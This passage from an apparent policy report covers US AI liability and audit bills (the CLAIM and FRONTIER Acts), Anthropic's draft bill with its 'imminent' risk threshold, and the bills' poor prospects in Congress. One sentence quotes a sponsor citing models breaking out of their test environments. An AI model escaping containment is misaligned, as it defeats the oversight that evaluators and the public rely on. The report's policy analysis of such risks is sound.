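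Trahan's separate liability proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that Trahan released it on 7 October, the same day that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic AI risks. Combined with the FRONTIER Act, the CLAIM Act would also make audits useful in lawsuits, because an auditor's warning that a company ignored would be valuable evidence. Companies would therefore have a reason to prefer auditors who don't put such warnings in writing.

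### Industry's draft and the bills' prospects

Several AI companies say they want regulation, but not all want the same kind. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. According to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), a company spokesperson said the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings, accept independent evaluation and maintain strong security. These requirements amount to input rules and an audit mandate.

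The dispute was over what the government could do with the results. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government act against a model only over imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The case for a high threshold is that officials might otherwise block useful models over speculative fears or for political reasons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. The word "imminent" causes much of the trouble, because an evaluator may be able to show that a model could help someone build a weapon long before anyone can show that an attack is near.

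Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said that "no industry gets to police itself" and pointed to models breaking out of their test environments. Maloy, another sponsor, argued that companies should have to show they have done the necessary work before their most powerful systems go into wide use, and was glad that Utah could still set its own safeguards.

None of the proposals is close to passing, and the accord's deadlines will arrive before any of them does. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should help bills whose sponsors are mostly Democrats. But bills that haven't passed by then expire, so Trahan and Schiff will have to reintroduce theirs. Overriding a veto also takes two-thirds of both chambers.
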